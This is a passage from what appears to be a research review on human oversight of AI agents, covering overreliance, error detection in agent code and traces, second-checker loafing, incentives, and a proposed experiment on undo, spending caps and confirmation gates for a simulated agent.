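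Trust and vigilance may also recover at different speeds. In the flight simulation, the constant-reliability group never caught up after the routine broke down. These participants had already seen individual failures, so they were responding to a sudden change rather than a first mistake. Still, their results suggest that even repeated failures may not restore vigilance immediately.

A safety net could make users react more or less strongly to an agent's first error. Users who reverse the damage with one click may barely remember the error, or they may notice it more because they had to click. An experiment could test this by placing the first error at the same point for all participants, giving only some of them an undo button, and recording how reliable they believe the agent is and how much they check it afterwards.

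### Carrying beliefs into the next task

In the 2026 experiment, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. If one participant's final estimate was 10 points higher than another's, their first estimate in the next task tended to be about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. At the lower rate, someone who finished a task believing the AI was 90% accurate would start the next about 18 points higher than someone who finished at 30%.

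Some of this link could come from people who give high ratings to everything. But the order of the tasks was random, and when the researchers left earlier beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's first estimate in the next one. Once they included those beliefs, accuracy had no further effect. The AI's accuracy therefore seems to have influenced later estimates by shaping people's beliefs about it.

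Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response and call the carry-over a bias, but this standard is too strict. Participants were using what looked like one system, so they could reasonably infer something about its skill at one task from its skill at another. A complete reset would be right only if they knew that the three accuracies were unrelated. As in the dispute over complacency, the size of the error depends on a benchmark that the researchers had to choose.

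With self-confidence held constant, a 10-point higher belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Before people had seen any answers, each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an estimate of the AI's accuracy about 8 points higher.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about safety nets. Each accuracy level was used in only one task, so differences in delegation between tasks could be due to the AI's reliability or to the tasks themselves. Participants also saw the correct answer after each round without any effort, so the study measured whether they let the AI answer, but not whether they would have made the effort to check.

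The carry-over is still a practical problem for experiments on undo. If participants practise on easy tasks that the agent always gets right, they will overestimate its reliability when they start the main tasks, which may hide or exaggerate the effect of the undo button. The agent should therefore make mistakes at the same rate in practice as in the main tasks. If the same people work both with and without undo, the researcher should also check whether their beliefs from the first half affect their choices in the second.

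## Error detection with language-model assistants and agents

Unlike participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people using a real agent have to find its mistakes themselves. A wrong program or report often looks as convincing as a right one. Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts a wrong output they could have caught.

### Scoring overreliance

Experimenters mix seeded errors with correct work and calculate two rates:

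- overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown
- underreliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ correct outputs shown

Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions, 10 of which are wrong. A user who approves 6 of the wrong deletions and blocks 9 of the correct ones has an overreliance rate of 60% and an underreliance rate of 10%. This user judged 85 deletions correctly, while someone who approved everything without looking would have judged 90 correctly. A user who checks the agent's work can therefore have lower overall accuracy than one who doesn't.

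A missed error is evidence of overreliance only if the person could have found it. Researchers can test this by giving the same questions to people without the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people which ingredient of a pictured meal to replace in order to cut its carbohydrates. Their simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people working alone chose the right ingredient in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion and a simple explanation.

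Another way to measure error detection is to record each person's own answer before they see the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with AI advice. When participants had been right alone and the AI was wrong, the median rate at which they kept their own answer was 42% in one group and 33% in the other.

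Definitions of overreliance also vary. In the meal experiment, people who saw the simple explanation copied the AI's wrong choice in 64% of cases and made a different wrong choice in 27%. Buçinca and colleagues counted only the copied choices as overreliance. Johnson counts every wrong answer a person gives when the AI is wrong, which would have put the rate at 91%.

These scores apply only to output that a person has seen. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied delegation separately from this situation, using a quiz competition between teams of people and AI agents. The 23 expert players made 387 decisions about whether to hand over a question without seeing the agent's answer, and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer they had seen. They rarely overrelied on misleading suggestions (1.5%) and more often failed to use correct ones (3.7%). This shows that people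 don't always overrely heavily on AI, at least when they are experts trying to win.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether programmers catch an agent's errors when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people, mostly with intermediate Python skills, each used a coding agent to write six functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that passed the automated checks. In the last two, it had a visible failure that made the checks fail and triggered a comment about the problem.

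Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results, or 39%. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different total. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it.

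The researchers traced how far participants got in each task:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. Almost everyone did some extra checking, so counting inspections alone would have made them look vigilant. Most failures came from checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant.

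Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. These ratings may help compare one person's work on different tasks, but they did not reliably show which participants checked more than others.

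Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Working carefully may have helped participants find defects, but the longer time also includes fixing them.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking on about 92% of tasks both before and after, so the gain seems to have come from better checks. Everyone received the feedback, so the improvement could be due to feedback, practice, or both.

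A visible failure may also have made people more alert, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people encountered those 11 defects. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their alertness had simply faded, the rate should have returned to about that level, so chance or differences between tasks probably contributed to the 9% rate.

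One participant explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", referring to the test cases and the automated checks. This suggests that the checks gave people a false sense of safety. The study cannot confirm this, because the researchers varied whether the checks exposed the defect but gave checks to every participant. Without them, people might have tested the code more carefully or handed it in untested.

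### Reading an agent's trail

Many agents leave an action trace, a record of their steps that may include screenshots and reasons for each action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether traces help people find errors. Its three studies used a web-browsing agent, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

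In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared ways of summarizing a trace. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two summaries were used with different tasks, which may explain the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can make a process look reasonable even if the agent carried out a step badly.

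For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the full trace. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

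Participants caught errors faster with the new interface than with the old one (230 seconds versus 271), but they were also more confident when they missed an error (an average of 4.8 out of 7, versus 3.6). The new interface showed a green tick beside every requirement recorded as met in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong, which may have given people false confidence. Participants missed only 11 errors in each condition, so the difference in confidence needs a larger test.

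### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Each website in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others. The article's results table shows that supervision helped in 10 of the 16 tasks, made no difference in four and worsened results in two, although the article's text reports that it helped in 14.

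Even these figures overstate what the supervisors noticed, because they measure how well the person and the agent did together. When the researchers had run Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. With a supervisor, avoidance was 91% or higher for each of the 11. The five designs on which Operator had stopped are a better test of human judgement:

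| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed necessary | 40% | 25% |

Supervision helped with four of these, although each percentage comes from only about 11 people. It did not make people more aware of manipulation. Participants reported noticing none in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected.

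The supervisors watched recordings, which they could pause or skip but not redirect. Skipping counted as rejecting the agent's actions, so people who skipped out of general caution could score as avoiding a manipulation they had not noticed.

### When accepting is the sensible choice

People may accept wrong output because checking it is not worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments in which 731 people had a simulated AI's help in finding the exits of mazes. Explaining the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes. It did on harder mazes, because following the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more.

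Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the choice as a formula. Suppose a correct result is worth B, a mistake costs L, and doing the task oneself takes effort worth c. If the AI is right with probability P_A and the person with probability P_H, the expected payoffs are

- accepting: P_A·B − (1 − P_A)L
- doing the task oneself: P_H·B − (1 − P_H)L − c

Accepting is at least as good when

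P_A ≥ P_H − c/(B + L)

A fully informed person may therefore accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are. A safety net makes this more likely because it recovers a share r of the loss L, leaving a loss of (1 − r)L.

Suppose a person would be right 90% of the time and the agent 80%. A correct result is worth $4, a mistake costs $16, and doing the task takes effort worth $1. The person does the task, because the agent's work would be worth accepting only if it were at least 85% accurate. If a safety net recovers three quarters of any loss, that threshold falls to 77.5% and the person accepts the agent's work. Mistakes become twice as common, but the expected loss still falls from $1.60 to $0.80. It would have fallen to $0.40 if the person had kept doing the task, so switching to the agent offsets one third of the reduction the safety net would otherwise have produced.

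The formula leaves out the option of checking the agent's work without redoing it, which often takes less effort. It also assumes that people know how accurate they and the agent are. The programmers who were confident about defective code did not know this, so effort alone cannot explain their mistakes.

### Paying for independent decisions

If accepting an AI's answer saves effort, paying people for that effort should make them accept less often. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then either accepted the answer or chose their own on another screen. Bonuses were paid for correct answers that participants chose themselves.

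| Pay per correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus a 3p bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus a 6p bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance, but the flat bonus did not improve accuracy. People who could earn it opened the second screen and then gave the AI's answer anyway 45% of the time, compared with 17% for people with no bonus. Some had probably reached the same conclusion themselves, but others admitted that they did it for the money. Measuring only acceptance would have made the flat bonus appear to improve oversight.

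The targeted bonus worked better where people could contribute something, but it also increased mental effort, and participants finished fewer photographs. The differences in overall accuracy are weak evidence for either scheme. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant after weighting the data, but the standardized differences were only about 0.1. An ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 would need a difference of about 0.36 to reach statistical significance.

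### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's suggestion or give their own answer first. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in their meal experiment, which had 199 participants after exclusions.

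When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced how often people copied it from 64% to 48%. It also raised how often they chose correctly from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% for people who had no AI. Across all questions, however, people chose the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as with simple explanations (56%).

Later results are mixed. In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the whole solution.

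Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They had 214 people review five documents that an AI had planned and drafted. Three of the plans had a seeded error that carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second considered what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

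People who looked for assumptions overrelied less than people who considered changes to the plan, but neither group differed significantly from those who just clicked. The group that looked for assumptions had the highest unadjusted accuracy. After adjusting for individual differences and the task, however, the researchers report that looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of an accurate judgement compared with clicking. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment does not establish that either exercise helped.

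### Higher stakes and recoverable mistakes

The effort account predicts that people will check more when a mistake has worse consequences for them. In one of the maze experiments, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance.

Johnson found the opposite in the bone-disease experiment. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, with a threshold of 90%. The AI was wrong about 12 of the 40 pictures. The higher-stakes group took longer to decide with AI advice, but they were no more accurate overall and relied more on the wrong advice.

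The difference may depend on whether effort can settle the question. People can check a maze solution by tracing the path to see whether it reaches the exit, but studying an ambiguous picture for longer may only make them less sure of their own answer and lead them to defer to the AI. But Johnson's study was small, and both groups gave the diagnoses a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so it is unclear how much the manipulation changed the stakes people perceived.

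*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports an experiment that varied both AI advice and stakes. Stakes did not significantly change the effect of advice on accuracy or on how often people withheld judgement, but they did change its effect on confidence, which was 10.5 points lower when something was at stake. As with the programmers' ratings, confidence and performance did not change together.

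These experiments changed what participants could gain or lose, but not whether they could reverse a mistake. The study by Pochampally and colleagues included both reversible and irreversible tasks, but the students' wish to check the results themselves did not differ significantly between the two kinds of task. The study had no seeded errors, so it could not show whether the students would have found any. Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to other people separately while keeping the stakes constant.

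Such an experiment with seeded errors could also test two conflicting predictions about undo. According to the effort account, people should miss more errors when they can reverse them, because each error does less harm. But if pressure makes people defer to the AI, as Johnson's results suggest, an undo button could help them trust their own judgement and find more errors.

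## Human effort when a second checker is present

The automated checks in the coding-agent study and the AI model that screened actions in Yan's study both acted as second checkers. A second checker is a safety net because it can catch an error the user misses. Unlike a spending cap, which stays the same however people behave, a human second checker may also relax, knowing that someone else is looking.

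### What a pair should catch

If two people each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 4% of errors (20% of 20%). If each catches only 65% because the other is there, together they miss about 12% (35% of 35%). That is still better than the 20% missed by one person working alone, but about half of the expected improvement is lost. If each caught only about 55%, the pair would do no better than one person who catches 80%.

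Two checkers can also catch fewer errors than expected even when neither puts in less effort. If 80 of 100 errors are obvious and nobody can spot the other 20, two careful people would find the same 80.

People have more reason to relax in larger teams. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In this calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

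### Loafing, responsibility and free-riding

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone, whatever the cause. One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible because others share the duty. Another is rational free-riding, in which people save effort because they expect the other checker to catch most errors.

The inbox example illustrates free-riding. A partner who catches 80% of errors has the same effect on the user's decision as an undo button that recovers 80% of losses. The user therefore skips the $2 check and expects $2 of harm. If the partner reasons the same way, nobody checks and the expected harm is $10.

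An experiment could separate the two causes by changing the partner's accuracy and the person's responsibility independently:

| Change | If people free-ride rationally | If people feel less responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The partner becomes less accurate | They check more | They check about as much as before |
| One person becomes answerable for missed errors, with the same pay and partner | They check about as much as before | They check more |

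These predictions are clearest if people care only about their pay and the team's result. Someone who wants to avoid embarrassment also has a selfish reason to check more when they are held accountable.

### A human partner

In the 2016 experiment, 36 people each handled three tasks in a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One task was to monitor automation that made 144 diagnoses. They could verify each diagnosis by opening two sensor readings. Some people worked alone. Others believed the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same process and that only the team's result would count.

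People working alone verified an average of 112 diagnoses, compared with 85 for people with a partner. Over the session, checking rose slightly among people working alone and fell slightly among those with a partner. Domeinski and colleagues had already found a similar drop in 2007.

Individual feedback can reduce or remove the effect of having a partner. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), people with a partner checked less and missed more failures, but the effect was smaller if they expected feedback on their own performance. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, but those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone.

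Feedback did not make the partner less useful, so people who cared only about the team's result had no new reason to check. This supports responsibility as an explanation, although people may also have wanted a good score for themselves.

Other evidence supports free-riding as an explanation. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when that reviewer was less reliable. Both causes may therefore contribute.

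People do not always loaf when there is a second checker. Cymek asked people to search 320 simulated X-ray images for a rare target, the letter E, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in sequence. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither searched less than people working alone.

In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a highly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was clearly significant, so the marks may have made first inspectors more careful as well as second inspectors less careful.

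Participants in these X-ray experiments had no other tasks. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people had other work to do and checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. Competing tasks may make the loss of vigilance worse, as with monitoring automation.

### A robot partner

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023, *Lean back or lean in?*) tested whether people also loaf when the other checker is a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received boards with defect marks that appeared to come from a robot arm but were scripted by the researchers. The marks included every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter.

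People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85%), while people working with the robot found 3.3 (66%). The reported p-value is 0.029, but it appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test of the same statistic gives about 0.07.

The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where and how long each participant searched. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, and their search times did not differ. The researchers excluded the last quarter, when the robot made its mistakes, from the statistical comparison of search effort, but average search times were similar then too.

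Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. There is little support for diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, because both groups said they felt responsible and had worked hard.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. People working alone had 96 defects to find, while people working with the robot had five that it had not marked. Research on visual search shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a partner. A third group, working alone on boards with five defects, would show how much of the difference came from rarity.

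### Better AI and less effort

If people free-ride rationally, a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1 and a person can guarantee one by making an effort that costs 20 cents. If the AI is right 75% of the time, making the effort leaves 80 cents and following the AI pays 75 cents on average, so the person makes the effort and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it pays more, and the person's accuracy falls to 85%.

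In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a model of this kind and tested it with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged 44 applicants for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. The applicants' details came from an international skills survey that had also measured this ability. Recruiters either had no AI help or received recommendations from an AI they knew to be 100%, 85% or 75% accurate. They made 12 practice decisions with feedback, then 32 without it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

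Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate judged applicants more accurately than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They also spent more time on each application and were less likely to follow the AI automatically. The effect came from more experienced recruiters.

This is good evidence that a better AI can reduce recruiters' effort, because Dell'Acqua assigned the AI at random and told recruiters its accuracy. But the two imperfect AIs used different algorithms, so they may have made different kinds of mistakes. If recruiters could spot one algorithm's mistakes more easily, effort would not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

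Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a much weaker effect in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026). They showed paid online participants an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, then asked them to judge the statement. They measured effort by how long participants took, whether they clicked a search link, and whether they reported using an outside source. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information.

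Participants' larger error was giving the AI too little weight. If a well-calibrated AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, someone who always answers "true" in such cases will be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants were significantly less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement.

Showing people the AI's estimate still improved their decisions overall. Agarwal and colleagues found that it worked best to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass uncertain cases to people. On those uncertain cases, seeing the AI's estimate barely improved people's decisions. The experiment used GPT-4o. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

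### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

The kind of help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Another AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers compared people who worked without help to people who saw different parts of this output or two opposing arguments.

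The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64% with this help and 62% without it, so there was no sign of overreliance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unaided people when the verdict was wrong.

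In a later round, unaided people from the same recruitment pool were more accurate than before, probably because they had practised. Search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, reduced it.

These results show overreliance, but not necessarily loafing, because someone may read an incorrect argument carefully and find it convincing. To tell whether people loafed or were persuaded, researchers would also need to record whether they opened the evidence and how closely they read it.

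### Feeling responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) directly studied how responsible people felt. Its 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone and had seven seconds to choose how to handle each of ten emergencies. An AI left six, four, two or one of the possible actions available, and participants could also reject them all. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but every action in the last one led to a crash.

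People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with more options, and felt that they had less influence over it and understood less. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options, so limiting users' choices does not necessarily make them feel less responsible if they still have a real choice.

Although the group with one option felt less responsible, it made faster and more accurate decisions, because the AI had removed almost every chance to make a mistake. The experiment did not test whether people check less when they feel less responsible. Testing that would require changing responsibility while giving people the same decisions to make.

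### When less effort is worthwhile

Reduced effort can be efficient if the other checker makes up for it. Suppose unchecked errors would cost $10 on average. One person who spends $2 on checking and catches 80% of errors leaves $2 of harm, for a total cost of $4. A second equally careful person reduces the harm to $0.40 but raises the total to $4.40. If both instead spend $1 and catch 65%, they let through about three times as many errors as the careful pair, leaving about $1.23 of harm, but the total falls to $3.23.

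To assess this argument, researchers have to measure the pair's combined result. Domeinski and colleagues did not do so in 2007, and neither did Manzey and colleagues in 2013. Later experiments allow the comparison:

| Experiment | One person alone | Pair or combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, 2016 | 112 of 144 diagnoses verified | 125 |
| X-ray images, marks hidden | 40% of targets found | 71% |
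| X-ray images, marks shown, last quarter | 36% of targets found | 67% |
| Circuit boards | About 80% of defects found | About 98% |
| Fact verification | 75% of sentences judged correctly | 91% |

The difference in the chemical plant was not statistically significant. The pair made about 169 checks in total, but many covered the same diagnoses. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, pairs also did no better than one person unless they expected individual feedback.

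Pairs searching X-ray images did much better than people working alone, and slightly better than two independent people with the solo group's accuracy would have done. But pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the session in the experiment with hidden marks, compared with 1.6 for one person.

The circuit-board study did not report a team score. The 98% comes from adding the 3.3 defects that people found to the robot's 91 correct marks, assuming that people kept all of those marks. The robot alone would have found 95% of the defects, so most of the gain came from the robot.

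The fact-verification system also beat the AI alone, which was right 88% of the time. However, the AI judged most sentences by itself, and people voted on the 280 uncertain ones after seeing the AI's evidence. The result supports dividing the work, but does not show that one person and an AI should both check every sentence.

The recruiter and fact-checking experiments also measured combined results, because they recorded the final decisions people made with AI help. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made worse decisions with the better AI. In the simple example above, the person is still better off following the better AI because they save effort, but an employer who cares only about accuracy would prefer the less accurate AI.

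Lower vigilance also does not always save useful time or effort. In the circuit-board experiment, people who worked with the robot missed more of the five defects and did not finish sooner. In Cymek and Manzey's earlier experiment, people who relied on their partner did not put the effort they saved on checking into the task that they alone were responsible for. The pairs still found more defects than one person.

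## Designing an experiment on delegation to a simulated agent

The field still lacks an experiment on undo, which could measure delegation, checking and final harm together. A simulated agent makes this practical because the researcher knows where every error is and no real file or bank account is at risk.

Suppose each participant runs the office of an imaginary firm, where an agent pays invoices, deletes duplicate files and changes bookings. Each task is a single action, either right or wrong. Participants start with a budget of 2,000 points, which they exchange for money at the end, and play by these rules:

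- A completed task earns its stated benefit.
- A wrong action costs 100 points, unless the participant objects in time and the agent corrects it.
- Objecting to a correct action cancels the task and forfeits the benefit.
- An inspection costs 2 points and opens the invoice, file or booking behind an action.

The session has three parts. Participants choose which of 12 tasks to delegate, then supervise 70 assigned tasks that contain seven seeded errors, and finally supervise the tasks they chose to delegate. The budget covers the largest possible loss. With a smaller budget, participants could run out of points, which would cap their losses in every group.

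### The menu and the price of an inspection

The menu lists three tasks of each kind below, with their benefits and error rates. The last three columns show the best choice under the first section's model for someone whose inspections catch 70% of errors. Two safety nets that each recover 80% of a loss leave 4% of it unrecovered when combined.

| Task | Benefit | Chance of error | No net | One net | Two nets |
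|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 2% | Delegate, no check | Delegate, no check | Delegate, no check |
| Routine | 6 | 10% | Delegate and check | Delegate, no check | Delegate, no check |
| Risky | 10 | 30% | Refuse | Delegate and check | Delegate, no check |
| Very risky | 12 | 50% | Refuse | Delegate and check | Delegate, no check |

The price of an inspection determines whether the experiment can detect a safety net's effect on checking. On a routine task, an inspection saves an average of 7 points without a net and 1.4 points with one. At a price of 2 points, a sensible participant would therefore inspect only without a net. They would inspect in both conditions at 1 point and in neither at 8 points, so at either of these prices the researcher could wrongly conclude that nets do not affect checking.

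Real participants will differ in how well they check, so the price needs a pilot test. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who differ in this ability. In the model, rewarding checking makes unchecked delegation less attractive, especially to workers who are moderately good at checking but have little reason to do it.

### Eight groups

The computer randomly assigns each participant to work with or without each of three safety nets: undo, a cap and a confirmation gate. This 2×2×2 factorial design has eight groups, ranging from no safety nets to all three.

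- **Undo.** After every ten tasks, a report reveals each missed error with a probability of 80%. Participants with undo can reverse the errors they know about. Everyone sees the report, so undo does not change what people learn about the agent.
- **Cap.** An error costs at most 20 points.
- **Gate.** The agent waits until the participant allows or denies the action. Without a gate, it acts after ten seconds unless the participant objects or is still inspecting.

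Undo and the cap each recover 80% of losses on average for someone who never inspects, so a difference between them would not simply reflect a more generous safety net. With undo, people also have a reason to inspect an action after the agent has carried it out, so the software should count these later inspections too.

The instructions must explain exactly what undo restores. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. The button in this experiment restores the previous state exactly, but a researcher could also test one that only compensates, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email.

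The factorial design uses each participant's data in three comparisons. The researcher estimates the effect of undo by comparing the four groups that have it with the four that do not, then regroups the same participants to estimate the effects of the cap and the gate.

### Separating protection from belief

Participants in the eight groups know which safety nets they have, so the comparison combines the effect of the protection itself with people's response to knowing about it. Falsely telling some participants that they have a cap could separate the two, but medical researchers have proposed an alternative that doesn't require deception.

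Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, use the term "two-by-two blind trial" for a design in which researchers randomly assign people to a high or low chance of treatment and tell them truthfully what that chance is. A second random draw determines who gets the treatment, and nobody learns its result until the end.

For a cap, the chances could be 90% and 10%. In the model, participants with a 90% chance stop inspecting routine tasks and those with a 10% chance continue. Expected harm per routine task is then:

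| Result of the draw | Told 10% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Cap | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The cap alone reduces harm by 2.4 points, the difference within the "told 10%" column. Believing in a cap that is not there increases harm by 7 points. With a 90% chance, the cap reduces harm by 8 points instead of 2.4, because there are more missed errors to limit. The extra 5.6-point reduction is the interaction between protection and behaviour. Together, the three effects reduce harm by 1 point, from 3 to 2.

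Chassang and colleagues looked for such effects in six existing antidepressant trials, in which the chance of receiving the drug ranged from 50% to 70%. People dropped out less often when the chance was higher, whether or not they received the drug. For paroxetine, the researchers found a benefit only when patients both received the drug and had a higher chance of getting it. The six trials recruited different patients, so the evidence that stated odds change behaviour is only suggestive.

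If the chance of a cap is 90%, only one in ten of those participants will have no cap. Such a small group would make the estimates imprecise in medicine, but it matters little in a simulation because participants cannot respond to a draw they have not seen. The researcher can calculate the harm from each person's missed errors both with and without a cap, although payment must still follow the actual draw.

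The same method works for undo if participants request reversals during the session and learn at the end whether the reversals succeeded, but it does not work for a gate because participants can see it.

### Outcomes

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Riskiness of chosen tasks | Chance of error × 100 points, added up over the tasks delegated from the menu |
| Vigilance | Inspections per task |
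| Hit rate | Wrong actions the participant objected to ÷ all wrong actions |
| False-alarm rate | Correct actions the participant objected to ÷ all correct actions |
| Completed value | Benefits earned, minus the cost of inspections |
| Final harm | Points lost to errors after any undo or cap |

In the model, the riskiness score is 36 points without a safety net and 276 with one. Someone who refuses every task scores zero, so the analysis can include everyone. An objection counts as a hit only if it comes before the report reveals the error.

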